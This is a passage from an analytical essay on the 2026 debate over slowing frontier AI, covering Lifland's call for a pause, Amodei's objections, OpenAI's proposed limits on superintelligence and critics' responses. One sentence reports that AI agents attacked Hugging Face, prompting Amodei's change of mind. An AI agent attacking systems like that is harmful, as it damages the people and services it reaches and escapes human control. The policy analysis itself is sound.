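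Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks even a two-year slowdown would be too short and expects that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants companies to pause research as soon as possible while the United States negotiates an international agreement (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). If China refused, he would want research to resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Both accept that losing to China would be bad, so they disagree mainly about how hard alignment is and whether China would agree to a deal.

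### Limits on superintelligence

Hours after Amodei's sequel appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They too praise AI's benefits and call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but they also propose that companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

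One proposal is to measure capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If a model typically assigns a probability of one in eight to the word that comes next, its perplexity is 8, and a lower figure is better. The measure is precise and takes little compute, but it could miss much of what makes an agent dangerous, because reinforcement learning can make a model far better at long tasks without improving its text prediction.

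Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to those that didn't. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, sarcastically wishes someone could do something about Altman's worry, implying that Altman himself could. This criticism is only partly fair, since OpenAI can slow itself down but not its rivals.

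Still, Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. The argument from progress can't support that position, which puts safety above the benefits and accepts that the two may conflict.

### Did the framing prepare the ground?

Altman, Musk and Hassabis did not need a gentler argument to persuade them that AI was dangerous, because all three had publicly shown in 2023 that they took the danger seriously. Musk signed an open letter that March calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Three years of talk about safety and progress might still have made it easier for Altman, Musk and Hassabis to endorse a slowdown. Amodei says he changed his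 mind because research sped up and agents attacked Hugging Face.

The framing doesn't seem to have won over many conservatives either. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in National Review, Terry (2026) wrote that Amodei's proposals had met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects more interest from the Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January after elections in which voters seemed unhappy about AI. Legislators who answer to those voters may need less reassurance that safety is good for growth. Some writers are nevertheless extending the argument that safety serves progress to the newer demand for a slowdown. Rao, for example, presents slowing down as a way to go faster.

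The argument that safety serves progress probably helped most inside the companies. An employee who loves the technology can sign a letter that begins by describing a better future. Amodei took a phrase from the July letter for his title, and a large group of his colleagues had already said in that letter that slowing down might be necessary.

Even if presenting safety as serving progress delayed blunt demands for a pause, a shortage of such demands can't be the main reason nobody slowed down, because people did ask for a pause in 2023 and companies and governments ignored them. Amodei thinks a pause that year "made little sense" because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

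But Amodei's answer covers only research on the models themselves. The employees wrote in July 2026 that the world still lacked the technical and governance tools to slow AI down deliberately. Those tools include ways to check what a data centre is training, legal permission for companies to discuss safety, and a channel for American and Chinese officials to verify each other's promises. Work on these tools could have started without a dangerous model, and three more years to develop them would have been useful.
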